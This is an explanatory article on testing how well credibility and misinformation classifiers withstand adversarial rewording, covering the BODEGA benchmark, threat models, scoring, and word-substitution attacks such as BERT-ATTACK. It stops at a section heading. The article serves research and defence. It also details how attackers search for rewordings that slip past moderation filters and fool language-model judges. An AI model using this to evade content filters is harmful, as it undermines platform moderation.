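# Automated Credibility Assessment: How Its Robustness Is Tested and What Can Be Proved

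## What does a credibility classifier decide, and what does robustness mean for it?

Automated credibility assessment is the use of software to judge whether a piece of writing should be believed. Research on it grew quickly after the 2016 United States presidential election, and computer scientists have since built programs that detect hyperpartisan news, propaganda, false claims and unconfirmed rumours. Someone whose post a platform has rejected can keep changing a few words and resubmitting it until a version gets through. A program's robustness is how well it withstands such attempts, and assessing it requires a fairly exact account of what the program does.

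### From a text to a label

A credibility classifier labels a text as either credible or non-credible. It computes a score s(x), usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the text x is to be non-credible, then compares that score with a threshold t. The output f(x) is 1 (non-credible) when s(x) > t and 0 (credible) otherwise. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) gives 0.5 as the typical threshold. The label doesn't show how close the score was to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, texts with scores of 0.51 and 0.99 are both labelled non-credible, although a tiny change to each text could change the first label and not the second.

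Credibility has no agreed definition. Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) reviewed 175 research papers in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* and found that researchers explain the word using related terms such as believability, trust and reliability. In their account, assessment has two steps. A program first detects credibility signals, which are small pieces of evidence such as biased wording or a logical fallacy, and then combines them into a score. The 2026 journal version covers nine categories of signal. Few systems carry out both steps with modern methods. Most detectors classify the text directly, and any signals they use are hidden inside a neural network. Srba and colleagues also insist that non-credible is a wider notion than false, since an article can be propaganda even when every sentence in it is accurate.

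Przybyła and colleagues divide the evidence a classifier can use into three kinds: the text's writing style, the truth of its claims, and its social context (who published it, who spread it and how people responded). Srba and colleagues count four because they separate the source's reputation from the pattern of spread. Checking claims requires something to check them against, and using social context requires data about accounts and sharing, while analysing style requires only the text.

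The drawback is that a style-based classifier has no access to facts. It has learned only how credible and non-credible outlets tend to write. There is some reason to expect style to carry information. Srba and colleagues describe work by Grieve and Woodfield on Jayson Blair, a New York Times reporter who invented stories, which found that his false articles were less dense with information and less confident in tone than his true ones. That evidence comes from a single reporter, though, and a style-based classifier can still misjudge a false report written in sober prose or a true one written in furious prose.

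### The four tasks

Robustness tests repeatedly use the same four tasks because Przybyła and colleagues collected them in a public benchmark called BODEGA. Each task has its own data and its own definition of a non-credible text.

In the hyperpartisan news task, a classifier decides whether an article comes from a source that takes an extreme left-wing or right-wing position. Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues (2019) built the data for a public competition, described in *SemEval-2019 Task 4*. They gathered 754,000 articles from 383 publishers and labelled each one by its publisher, not its content, using two lists by media professionals at BuzzFeed News and Media Bias/Fact Check. A balanced report on a hyperpartisan site therefore counts as non-credible, and a diatribe in a mainstream paper counts as credible.

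Kiesel and colleagues never let the same publisher appear in both the training and the test articles, because a program might learn publishers' house styles instead of partisanship. They still came to suspect the labels, since the articles that would best teach a program to tell house style from partisanship are untypical of their publisher and therefore have the wrong label. For a second, smaller collection, three people judged each of 1,273 articles on its own, which gives an idea of how much the labels matter. The team that came first on these hand-labelled articles, with 82.2 per cent accuracy, came eighth on the publisher-labelled ones. The team that came first on the publisher-labelled articles, with 70.6 per cent, came 27th on the hand-labelled ones. BODEGA uses the publisher labels.

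For propaganda, the unit of classification is a sentence. Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, had six professional annotators mark passages in 536 news articles that use any of fourteen techniques, among them loaded language, name-calling and appeals to fear. Two annotators worked on each article separately and then settled doubtful cases with a third person. The organisers included only techniques that a reader can recognise without looking anything up, so the task is about style by design. They left out card stacking, for example, because spotting it requires comparing several sources. Przybyła and colleagues took the 371 articles with public annotations, split them into sentences and counted a sentence as non-credible if it overlapped a marked passage. One such sentence, which the annotators marked as flag-waving, is a rhetorical question about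 whether any outcome could justify another American war in a region where earlier ones went badly. It contains little that a fact-checker could check.

The third task, fact checking, does supply evidence. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) collected 185,445 claims by asking annotators to write short claims from Wikipedia sentences and then alter them, for instance by paraphrasing, negating or swapping one person or place for another. In a separate round, annotators who did not know which sentence a claim came from marked it as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and recorded the sentences that justified a verdict. On a sample that five people labelled, agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

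BODEGA gives the classifier a claim and the relevant evidence, and excludes claims that lack enough information. The classifier only has to decide whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim, not find the evidence itself. The benchmark has 172,763 training pairs, while FEVER's own training set has 109,810 supported and refuted claims, so some claims must appear in more than one pair.

Style affects the verdict even here. *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022) cites a 2019 finding by Schuster and colleagues that negation in a FEVER claim correlates so strongly with the verdict "refuted" that a program given only the claim does as well as one also given the evidence. Thorne and colleagues had tried to prevent this by highlighting claims that contained "not" while annotators were writing them, but this evidently wasn't enough.

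Rumour detection has the least intuitive label. *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga and colleagues, 2017) defines a rumour as information that is unverified when someone posts it, and it may turn out to be correct. Professional journalists followed up the rumours in PHEME, a collection of Twitter threads about breaking news, and *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) reports that "true" was the most common verdict.

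Han, Gao and Ciravegna (2019), in *Neural Language Model Based Training Data Augmentation*, enlarged this collection automatically. They took tweets about six events, including the Boston Marathon bombings and the Charlie Hebdo attack, and labelled a tweet as a rumour if its wording was close enough to that of a known rumour. The method is rough, and it matched a tweet about Uber promising free rides during the Sydney hostage crisis to the rumour that Uber had introduced surge pricing there. Filtering left 3,828 rumours and 7,351 non-rumours. Przybyła and colleagues joined each opening post and its replies into a single text, and kept the Charlie Hebdo threads out of the training data.

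The sizes in BODEGA are as follows. The attack texts are the ones that a tester tries to reword.

| Task | One text is | Non-credible means | Training texts | Attack texts | Non-credible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | an article | its publisher is on a list of hyperpartisan outlets | 60,235 | 400 | 50.00% |
| Propaganda | a sentence | annotators marked a technique in it | 12,675 | 416 | 29.42% |
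| Fact checking | a claim with evidence | the evidence refutes the claim | 172,763 | 405 | 51.27% |
| Rumours | a post with replies | the post was an unverified report, or resembled one | 8,694 | 415 | 32.68% |

### Moderation and the arrival of large language models

Platforms use text classifiers to moderate what their users post. Przybyła and colleagues, drawing on accounts from 2022, describe classifiers that either filter posts before a human moderator looks at them or act on their own, as at Google and Twitter. Wrongly flagging a post and wrongly passing one both do harm, and Kiesel and colleagues warned that filtering by hyperpartisanship needs careful handling to avoid unwarranted censorship. Laboratory results are also an unreliable guide to performance on a platform. Srba and colleagues, who include staff of the news agency AFP and the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, report from experience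 that trained models often fall short on live data.

The classifiers that come with BODEGA are neural networks, each trained for a single task. They range from a small recurrent network to GEMMA 7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. Newer systems often use a general-purpose large language model instead. Srba and colleagues cite an early case in which Leite and colleagues used such a model to detect 19 credibility signals without any training examples. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys more complex designs. In some, the model retrieves documents and checks a claim against them. In others, several model-driven agents browse the web, use tools and pass results to each other. Such systems can find facts that a style-based classifier lacks, but they also give an opponent more ways to attack, since anyone can write a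 document in the hope that the system will retrieve it.

### Robustness to rewording

Przybyła and Saggion (2023), in *ERINIA*, define robustness as a model's ability to keep its expected accuracy when the author of the content tries to mislead it. The ERINIA project, an EU-funded fellowship at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, studied how credibility classifiers behave when authors try to evade them. It ran from November 2022 to October 2024 and produced BODEGA.

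One of the propaganda sentences shows that changing a single word can be enough to mislead a classifier. The sentence begins "Despite the hysteria of the left" and goes on to call the Trump administration firm in its dealings with Russia. The annotators had marked it as propaganda, and BODEGA's recurrent network gave it the same label with 94.76 per cent certainty. BERT-ATTACK, a program that searches for damaging word replacements, then tried 26 rewordings and ended with one that replaced "Despite" with "Given" but kept "hysteria". The network labelled the new version as free of propaganda with 54.65 per cent certainty, which means the score had dropped from about 0.95 to about 0.45, just under the threshold.

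The reworded sentence is an adversarial example, a text altered so that the classifier's answer changes but the meaning and the correct label do not. Researchers call the classifier under attack the victim. This example is debatable, because "Given" turns a concession into a reason, but Przybyła and colleagues regard the change in meaning as small, and the sentence is no less propagandistic. Such disputes are hard to avoid with text, because readers can see a changed word and someone has to judge whether the meaning is the same. The early work on adversarial examples dealt with images, where an attacker can alter pixels so slightly that a viewer barely notices.

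The size of a change is easy to measure with edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The edit distance between the two versions of the sentence is 1 if counted in words and 6 if counted in characters. Edit distance does not measure changes in meaning. Inserting "not" changes only one word but reverses a claim, while a faithful paraphrase may require twenty word edits.

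Accuracy differs from robustness because it is measured on texts that nobody chose in order to defeat the classifier. A classifier can label 95 out of 100 texts correctly and still mislabel some slight rewording of each of those 95. A classifier that calls every text credible is robust, because no rewording can change its answer, but it is right only half the time on a balanced test set.

Performance on new topics is a separate matter, because it can drop even when nobody is trying to fool the classifier. Han and colleagues trained a rumour detector on four news events and tested it on a fifth, repeating this for each of the five. On test sets with equal numbers of rumours and non-rumours, accuracy was 74.2 per cent for the Charlie Hebdo attack but 51.4 per cent, barely better than chance, for the unrest in Ferguson. Additional training data raised the Ferguson figure to 65.7 per cent, but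 this does not show how the detector would perform if someone reworded tweets to fool it.

### What the attacker knows, may change and wants

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. A white-box attacker has the model itself and can calculate which words raise the score most, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's answers. Przybyła and colleagues consider both settings unrealistic for a social network. Platforms seldom publish their filters and probably update them often, but an outsider can still guess a good deal about them because developers tend to build on the same few popular designs.

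BODEGA therefore assumes a grey-box setting, in which the attacker knows the general architecture and has the training data. Each query submits a text to the victim and returns the score as well as the label. The score helps the attacker considerably, because a drop from 0.95 to 0.70 shows that a change is worth pursuing even when the label stays the same. BODEGA counts queries but does not limit them. An attack that succeeds under these conditions might fail against a platform that reveals only its decision and blocks an account after ten rejections.

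The attacker may change any part of the text, including the evidence in fact checking and other people's replies in rumour detection. Przybyła and colleagues defend this by arguing that users write all of this material and an attacker can influence it to some degree. That is plausible for replies, which an attacker can post from a second account, but it is harder to rewrite the encyclopaedia passage that refutes one's claim.

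An untargeted attack aims for any change in the classifier's answer. It counts as a success even if it gets a credible article labelled non-credible or corrects the classifier's mistake, though neither is of much use to a propagandist. A targeted attack aims for one particular outcome. In BODEGA, it starts with a non-credible text that the classifier has correctly classified, and it succeeds only if the reworded version is classified as credible.

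### Testing and proof

Every robustness test is a search for an adversarial example. Finding one, as when replacing "Despite" with "Given" flips the label, proves that the classifier is vulnerable on that text, and nobody needs to understand the inside of the network to accept the proof. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence, because a longer search might have succeeded. If the tester had stopped BERT-ATTACK after twenty attempts, the results would have listed the same sentence as having withstood attack.

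Trying every possible change becomes infeasible as the number of replacements grows. Przybyła and Saggion put the number of ways to make k word replacements at (V × N)^k for a text of N words and a dictionary of V words. The sentence about Russia has 23 words, so with a dictionary of 10,000 words there are 230,000 ways to make one replacement. A computer could run the classifier on all of them, which would amount to a proof for that small set. For three replacements, the formula gives about 12 quadrillion ways.

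Let S(x) be a stated set of changed versions of a text x, such as every text within an edit distance of three words. A test looks for an x′ in S(x) with f(x′) ≠ f(x), where f is the classifier. If S(x) is too large to check in full, a test that finds no such x′ does not show that none exists. Showing that requires a proof that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x), which researchers call a certificate. A certificate guarantees nothing about texts outside S(x). In moderation, the set that matters is all rewordings with the same meaning, but no one has managed to specify exactly which texts belong to it. Proofs therefore use a cruder set, which includes plenty of nonsense that no propagandist would post and omits paraphrases that many would.

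## How is a successful attack defined and scored?

An attacker who rewords a rejected text wants to change the classifier's answer while keeping the text's meaning, and these aims conflict. Replacing a false story about vaccines with a cake recipe would probably change the answer, but it would lose the story's meaning. A tester therefore has to decide how much change to allow, or how much to deduct from the attack's score for it.

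### Fixing a limit on change

Most testers set a limit in advance on how an attack may change a text. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give a general definition in which an adversarial example x′ must achieve a goal, such as changing the model's output (f(x′) ≠ f(x)), while meeting a list of constraints on how it may differ from x. Their constraints concern meaning, grammar, overlap in characters and whether a reader would suspect tampering. In their example, Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", replacing "summer's" with "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, and replacing "compare" with "compares" breaks the one on grammar. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but a reader may well suspect tampering.

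Testers often use a sentence encoder to check automatically that x′ keeps the meaning of x. The encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. They compare the two texts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, and reject x′ if the similarity is below a threshold.

Once the limit is in place, the tester can count successes. Let A be the classifier's accuracy on unaltered texts. Let R be the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an adversarial example within the limit. Robust accuracy, the share of test texts that the classifier still gets right after the tester has tried the attack on them, is then

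robust accuracy = A × (1 − R).

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, tested a news-topic classifier that classified 93.7 per cent of unaltered texts correctly. They counted a rewording only if its cosine similarity to the original was above 0.8. Their attack succeeded on 82.7 per cent of the correctly classified texts, which implies a robust accuracy of about 16 per cent.

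Robust accuracy counts a text as lost if even one rewording works, however many others fail. Xu and colleagues also propose a measure, ρ, that takes the failed rewordings into account. It considers every pair of a text and a vocabulary word, and gives the share of pairs in which the classifier's answer stays right whichever single word of the text the vocabulary word replaces. For the same classifier, ρ was about 90 per cent, but an attacker can choose from some 30,000 words and needs only one that works.

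Robust accuracy also depends heavily on the limit. Morris and colleagues took TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms, and asked people which thresholds would keep the meaning intact. Based on the answers, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, and added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95 per cent to 5–15 per cent. A tester could therefore have reported the same classifiers as nearly defenceless or as fairly robust, depending on the limits used.

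Loose limits can also make one attack look better than another. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than that of an older attack based on a genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues applied the same constraints to both, the older attack had a slightly higher success rate.

Przybyła and colleagues see no easy way to limit how many words an attack may change in a credibility task, because it is unclear how many words someone could replace in a real news story before it lost its credibility. A limit of dozens of words could suit a long article but would be far too loose for a one-sentence claim. The hyperpartisan news labels also come from the publisher, so rewording an article never makes its label formally wrong.

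### The BODEGA score

Przybyła and colleagues therefore turned the usual approach round. Instead of limiting the change and counting altered answers, BODEGA requires an altered answer and then measures how little the text has changed. The score for one text is a product of three parts:

BODEGA score = confusion score × semantic score × character score.

The confusion score is 1 if the classifier's answer changes and 0 if it does not, or if the attack produces nothing.

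The character score compares spelling. If d(x, x′) is the edit distance in characters and |x| is the length of x, then

Char_score(x, x′) = 1 − d(x, x′) / max(|x|, |x′|).

The scoring gives credit to tricks that rely on appearance, such as writing "ca||" for "call", which a reader may not notice. The software ignores differences in capitalisation and spacing because many attack programs lose the original capitalisation and spacing when they split a text into words.

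The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a neural network built to compare machine-generated sentences, such as translations, with reference sentences. It returns roughly 1 for identical texts and 0 for unrelated ones, and BODEGA clips any value outside that range. Its training included artificial examples of contradiction, so an inserted "not" should lower the score more than a synonym does. Przybyła and colleagues also tried two other similarity measures and found no decisive evidence that any of the three was best.

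BLEURT compares single sentences. For longer texts, BODEGA splits both versions into sentences, pairs each sentence with its closest match and averages the results, so damage to one sentence has little effect on the score of a long text. If an attack ruins one sentence in a twenty-sentence article, and BLEURT gives that sentence 0.2 and each untouched one 1, the semantic score is still 0.96. In the fact-checking task, the software compares only two parts, the claim and its evidence, so a claim that scores 0.5 next to untouched evidence gives an overall score of 0.75.

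The result for a whole attack is the average BODEGA score over all the texts in the attack set, with failures counting as 0. BODEGA also reports the score's three parts separately. The confusion score is the share of texts whose label changed, while the semantic and character scores are averages over the successes only. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) lists a confusion score of 0.80, a semantic score of 0.72 and a character score of 0.91 for BERT-ATTACK against BODEGA's recurrent network, the BiLSTM, on propaganda. Their product is 0.52, and the reported BODEGA score is 0.53. The two differ slightly because of rounding and because an average of products is not quite the product of averages.

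Multiplying the parts avoids setting a limit but imposes an arbitrary trade-off between success and similarity. If the character score is ignored, an attack that changes the label of half the texts and keeps their meaning perfectly scores 0.5. An attack that changes every label with a semantic score of 0.5 gets the same result, although it may not have produced a single usable text. In the benchmark's results for hyperpartisan news, the BAE attack changed 60 per cent of the labels with a semantic score of 0.61 and the PWWS attack changed 79 per cent with a semantic score of 0.48, yet their BODEGA scores were almost the same, at 0.36 and 0.37.

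The character score also penalises thorough rewriting, even when it preserves the meaning. A perfect paraphrase with a character score of 0.4 cannot score above 0.4 overall, though it could still serve a propagandist's purpose. The measure suits attacks that change a few words, and a low score does not show that a complete rewrite is harmless.

### A worked example

For example, BERT-ATTACK changed the BiLSTM's verdict on the propaganda sentence by replacing "Despite" with "Given", so the confusion score is 1. The original has 131 characters, counting spaces and punctuation, and the new version has 129. The edit distance between them is 6, so the character score is 1 − 6/131, or about 0.954.

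The semantic score has to be assumed here. If it is 0.72, the average that Fazla and colleagues report for this attack and victim on propaganda, the BODEGA score is 1 × 0.72 × 0.954, or about 0.69. If BLEURT rated this pair at 0.9, the BODEGA score would be 0.86. If the network's score for propaganda had dropped only to 0.51 instead of 0.45, the verdict would not have changed and the BODEGA score would be 0.

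### Counting queries

The BODEGA score doesn't depend on how many queries an attack makes, so the benchmark also reports the average number of queries per text. BERT-ATTACK needed 26 tries to find "Given", but its score would have been the same after 2,600. On the propaganda task, averaged over four victim models, the genetic algorithm scored 0.49 with 887 queries per text, while BERT-ATTACK scored 0.46 with 76.

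On a real platform, that difference could decide which attack is usable. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) cites estimates that social media platforms allow a user 10 to 100 posts a day. At those rates, 887 queries would take 9 to 89 days, and 76 would take one to eight. The paper uses the BODEGA score but caps the number of queries. Przybyła and colleagues chose not to set a cap because services differ, and because an attacker with the training data can build a copy of the classifier and query the copy as often as necessary.

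### Does a high score mean that the meaning survived?

Przybyła and colleagues checked their BODEGA score by reading 80 adversarial examples. They took the 20 highest-scoring examples in each task, all produced by BERT-ATTACK against the BiLSTM, and sorted them by the effect of each change.

| Effect of the change | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
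| Meaning identical | 6 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 23 |
| Characters or punctuation altered | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| Grammar altered | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Meaning slightly altered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Larger change, but only in minor sentences | 13 | – | – | 2 | 15 |
| Meaning substantially altered | 1 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 14 |

They count everything except the last row as a success, which gives 66 of 80, or 82.5 per cent. Thirteen of the 14 failures are in rumour detection and fact checking. Replies in a Twitter thread move away from the opening post rather than repeating it, so changing a word or two can alter the meaning of the whole thread. News articles repeat themselves, so changing one sentence seldom alters the overall meaning.

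In one of the failed claims, BERT-ATTACK changed the year of the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* from 1986 to 1987, an edit distance of one character, but did not change the evidence, which gives 1986. If the network had correctly judged the original claim to be supported, its new verdict of "refuted" was also correct, and BODEGA counted a correct answer as a successful attack.

The figure of 82.5 per cent is generous, partly because it includes the 15 texts with larger changes in minor sentences. In one of them, "east Aleppo" became "south Aleppo", which kept the article's slant but made it factually wrong. Without those 15 texts and the six with slight changes of meaning, the share is 45 of 80, or 56 per cent. The sample also contains only the best-scoring examples of a strong attack against a weak victim, for which small changes are often enough. It is weak evidence about the hundreds of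 lower-scoring examples behind an average, or about tougher victims that require larger changes.

Human raters in a 2024 shared task judged that only 7 per cent of the fact-checking examples they read from an attack called BeamAttack kept their meaning, though Fazla and colleagues report BODEGA scores of about 0.8 for the attack on fact-checking. BeamAttack generates several successful rewordings and submits the one that BLEURT rates highest. This favours any rewordings that BLEURT overrates, and BODEGA also uses BLEURT to calculate its score.

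### What readers make of adversarial text

Studies of other classification tasks have repeatedly found that people reject some changes that pass automatic checks. Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes made by two attacks preserved the meaning of the text, on a scale where 4 meant "agree" and 5 meant "strongly agree". The average rating was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic algorithm. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Morris and colleagues suspect that earlier studies got higher ratings because they asked whether two texts were similar, and people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if they mean different things.

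Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause by examining 26,600 word replacements by PWWS, which takes its synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. Only about 20 per cent were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the text. Another 75 per cent were synonyms of some other sense, as when "urge" replaces "recommend" in the review "I highly recommend it". Chiang and Lee classified the replacements using WordNet and a program that identifies word senses, rather than human judges, so the exact shares are uncertain.

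Sentence encoders did not filter out invalid replacements. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with their antonyms, cosine similarity stayed about as high as when they used synonyms. Replacing words with random common ones mostly left it above 0.8, and attacks often set their threshold at around 0.85 or lower. Two sentences that share most of their words get similar embeddings whatever the remaining words mean. Similarity scores for valid and invalid replacements overlap so much that no threshold separates them. A strict threshold such as 0.98 therefore rejects some valid replacements along with the invalid ones, which can make a classifier look more robust than it is.

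The grammar checker also missed most of the wrong verb forms in a test by Chiang and Lee. They put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into correct news texts, and the checker reported 0.97 errors per text. The stricter version of TextFooler had passed this checker every time, but Chiang and Lee found that many of its changes were wrong verb forms.

The largest study of readers is by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*. They showed 378 people original reviews and versions altered by nine attacks, and asked whether each review was positive or negative. Participants gave 28 per cent of the altered reviews a different label from the original. The attacks account for about 17 percentage points of this, since participants also disagreed with the official label on 11 per cent of the unaltered reviews. The results varied widely between attacks. Participants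 gave the right label to 55 per cent of BAE's examples, little better than guessing, and to 71 per cent of BERT-ATTACK's, while four of the nine attacks did about as well as unaltered text.

The number of changed words made no detectable difference to whether readers chose the original label, which is a further reason to doubt limits based on the number of changed words. Participants suspected computer alteration in 60 per cent of the adversarial examples and 21 per cent of the originals. This matters more in a newspaper article than in a tweet, where clumsy wording stands out less.

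None of these studies tested credibility classifiers or BLEURT. Dyrmishi and colleagues used reviews of at most 50 words, in which one adjective can determine the label. The results are strong evidence against embedding thresholds and weaker evidence against the BODEGA score. The manual analysis and the BeamAttack ratings test that score more directly.

### Language models as judges of meaning

Having people read every adversarial example is slow. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, averaged most of their experiments over ten runs but ran those with rewritten articles only once, partly because they had to check by hand that the rewriting had preserved the facts. Testers have begun to use a large language model to judge whether the original and altered texts mean the same thing. *A new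 way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) says that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology group behind the single-word attack did this, although the 2024 version of the paper by Xu and colleagues reports using embeddings and human raters. Those raters judged that 69 to 93 per cent of the examples kept their original label, depending on the attack and the dataset.

The best support for using language models as judges comes from *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which compared a model with two human annotators on 150 examples. The model's agreement with the two annotators was 0.68 and 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, and the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.63. The model did as well as a second person would have, but the annotators' score also shows that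 careful readers disagree fairly often about whether a meaning has changed.

Such judges may err more in one direction than the other. In *SECA* (2025), which rewords questions to make language models answer falsely, the judge accepted every pair that either of two annotators accepted, but one annotator rejected 23 per cent of the pairs the judge accepted and the other rejected 32 per cent. A judge that accepts too many pairs inflates the attack's success rate and makes the victim look weaker than it is.

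A language model used as a judge can also miss when a rewording turns hearsay into fact. *FACTWASH* (2026) studies AI systems that make this change when they store notes for later use. A language model had to decide whether each note would mislead a later reader, and on real output it missed 14 of the 20 notes that a human labeller had flagged. Its explanations typically cited the fact that the note kept the core claim, but overlooked the loss of a qualifier such as "reportedly". A larger model did better but still missed some, and a different prompt might help. In rumour detection the label depends on whether a report is verified, so a judge with this weakness could approve a rewording that changes the correct label.

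An attacker can also target the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested language-model judges against 15 attack techniques and cites earlier work in which subtle edits to a text changed the verdict. If an attack program uses a judge during its search, it will tend to find texts that the judge wrongly accepts, much as TextFooler found texts with errors that the grammar checker missed. Testers can reduce this risk by scoring the results with a different judge from the one used in the search, and by having people read a random sample that includes low-scoring examples.

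## How do testers search for texts that fool a classifier?

BERT-ATTACK needed only 26 tries to find "Given", although the propaganda sentence has an enormous number of possible rewordings. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give a formula for the number that word replacement alone can produce. If a text has W words and each has T possible substitutes, each word can take T + 1 forms, counting the original, so the number of variants is

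(T + 1)^W − 1.

With 20 substitutes for each of its 23 words, the sentence has about 2.6 × 10^30 variants. The methods in this section differ mainly in how they choose the few variants to submit to the classifier.

An attacker who has an image classifier can calculate how to shift every pixel slightly so that the classifier makes a mistake. Text offers no such small steps, because there is nothing halfway between "Despite" and "Given". In BODEGA the attacker has only the score as a guide. Yoo and colleagues write the quantity that the search tries to raise as

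score(x′) = 1 − F_y(x′),

where F_y(x′) is the probability that the victim assigns to the correct label y. With two labels and a threshold of 0.5, the attack has succeeded once this quantity passes 0.5.

*LBA* (2026) presents an attack on classifiers that return only a label. The attack needs very few queries, but its rewordings are often clumsy. On film reviews, GPT-4o gave them a fluency score of 38 per cent, compared with 28 to 34 per cent for four rival methods.

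### The common loop

Most attacks that replace words use a similar greedy search, which takes the best change available at each step and never revises it. The attack ranks the words in a text by their influence on the classifier's score, then tries substitutes for the most influential one. If a substitute flips the label, the attack stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that moved the score furthest and goes on to the next word in the ranking.

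Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, measure a word's influence by hiding it. Let o_y(S) be the victim's raw output for the correct label y on the sentence S, and let S∖w be the same sentence with a blank in place of the word w. The influence of w is

I_w = o_y(S) − o_y(S∖w).

A large value means the victim relied heavily on w. Hiding the words of the propaganda sentence one at a time takes 23 queries, so the ranking probably used most of the 26 tries, and BERT-ATTACK reached "Given" after testing only a few substitutes.

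The substitutes come from BERT, a language model that Google trained to predict missing words from their context. Li and colleagues leave the original word visible when they use BERT to generate candidates. If they hid "cat" in "I like the cat", the context wouldn't favor "cat" over "dog". BERT's candidates can also include antonyms. Li and colleagues remove these with a dictionary when the task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones, but they don't describe a filter for other tasks.

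The BERT-ATTACK attack reduced a fake-news classifier's accuracy from 97.8 to 15.5 per cent on articles averaging 885 words. It changed 1.1 per cent of the words, or about ten per article, and used 1,558 queries per article. Another attack, TextFooler, reduced accuracy to 19.3 per cent, but it changed 11.7 per cent of the words and used 4,403 queries per article.

Ranking the words in a long text takes many queries, one for each word, before the attack changes anything. Yoo and colleagues tested whether ranking was worth the extra queries by also replacing words in random order. In one test on Yelp reviews, random order lowered the success rate against BERT from 92 to 72 per cent and raised the share of changed words from 4.7 to 7.5 per cent. In another, with substitutes from WordNet, random order lowered the success rate only from 55 to 54 per cent and halved the number of queries.

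Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, looked for a way to rank words by influence using fewer queries. An existing method splits the text in half, keeps the half that affects the score more, and repeats this until one word is left. It can overlook important words, and on film reviews it used more queries in total than word-by-word ranking did (484 against 425 for one victim). Belde and colleagues instead find the most influential sentence and then rank the words inside it, which took 362 queries for the same victim. Their headline reduction of up to 26 per cent is relative to the halving method, as in the fall from 484 to 362. Compared with word-by-word ranking, their sentence method used 15 per cent fewer queries for this victim and saved none for Llama 3, the largest model they tested.

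### What the attacks change

BODEGA includes eight attack programs, all published between 2018 and 2020. They are still in common use. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which proposes a way to detect adversarial texts, lists TextFooler, PWWS and BAE as state-of-the-art word-level attacks. The query counts below are Przybyła and colleagues' averages over BODEGA's four victims.

| Attack | What it changes | Source of the changes | Search | Queries per propaganda sentence | Queries per news article |
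|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | characters | simulated typing errors | ranked words | 27 | 391 |
| PWWS | words | WordNet | ranked words | 132 | 2,052 |
| TextFooler | words | word embeddings | ranked words | 62 | 793 |
| BERT-ATTACK | words | BERT | ranked words | 76 | 910 |
| BAE | words, with insertions | BERT | ranked words | 33 | 589 |
| Genetic | words | word embeddings | population | 887 | 1,741 |
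| SememePSO | words | HowNet, a database of word meanings | population | 100 | 309 |
| SCPN | whole sentences | a paraphrasing network | none | 12 | 12 |

DeepWordBug inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces letters in an influential word. A reader can still recognise the misspelt word, but it may not be in the classifier's vocabulary, in which case the classifier loses a cue. The altered text looks almost the same as the original, but the attack often fails because some labels flip only when a whole word changes.

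Of the word-level attacks, PWWS needs the most computation to rank words. It multiplies the effect of hiding a word by the effect of the word's best substitute, so it must try every substitute for every word before it makes its first change. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which looks for words with similar embeddings and accepts only those that are the same part of speech as the original. The computation TextFooler needs grows in proportion to the length of the text.

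BERT-ATTACK and BAE both take suggestions from BERT, which depend on the surrounding sentence. Przybyła and colleagues think this is why BERT-ATTACK outperforms attacks that use a thesaurus or fixed embeddings. But BAE, despite its similar design, flipped far fewer labels in their tests, and they attribute the gap to smaller details of implementation. A classifier's resistance to one attack is therefore poor evidence that it will resist a similar one.

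SCPN rewrites whole sentences with a neural network trained on examples made by translating English into Czech and back. It generates about a dozen paraphrases without using the target classifier's score, and on news articles it keeps hardly any of the original text. Its poor results reflect an old paraphraser and an unguided search, so they don't show how well rewriting by a modern language model would work.

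### Keeping more than one candidate

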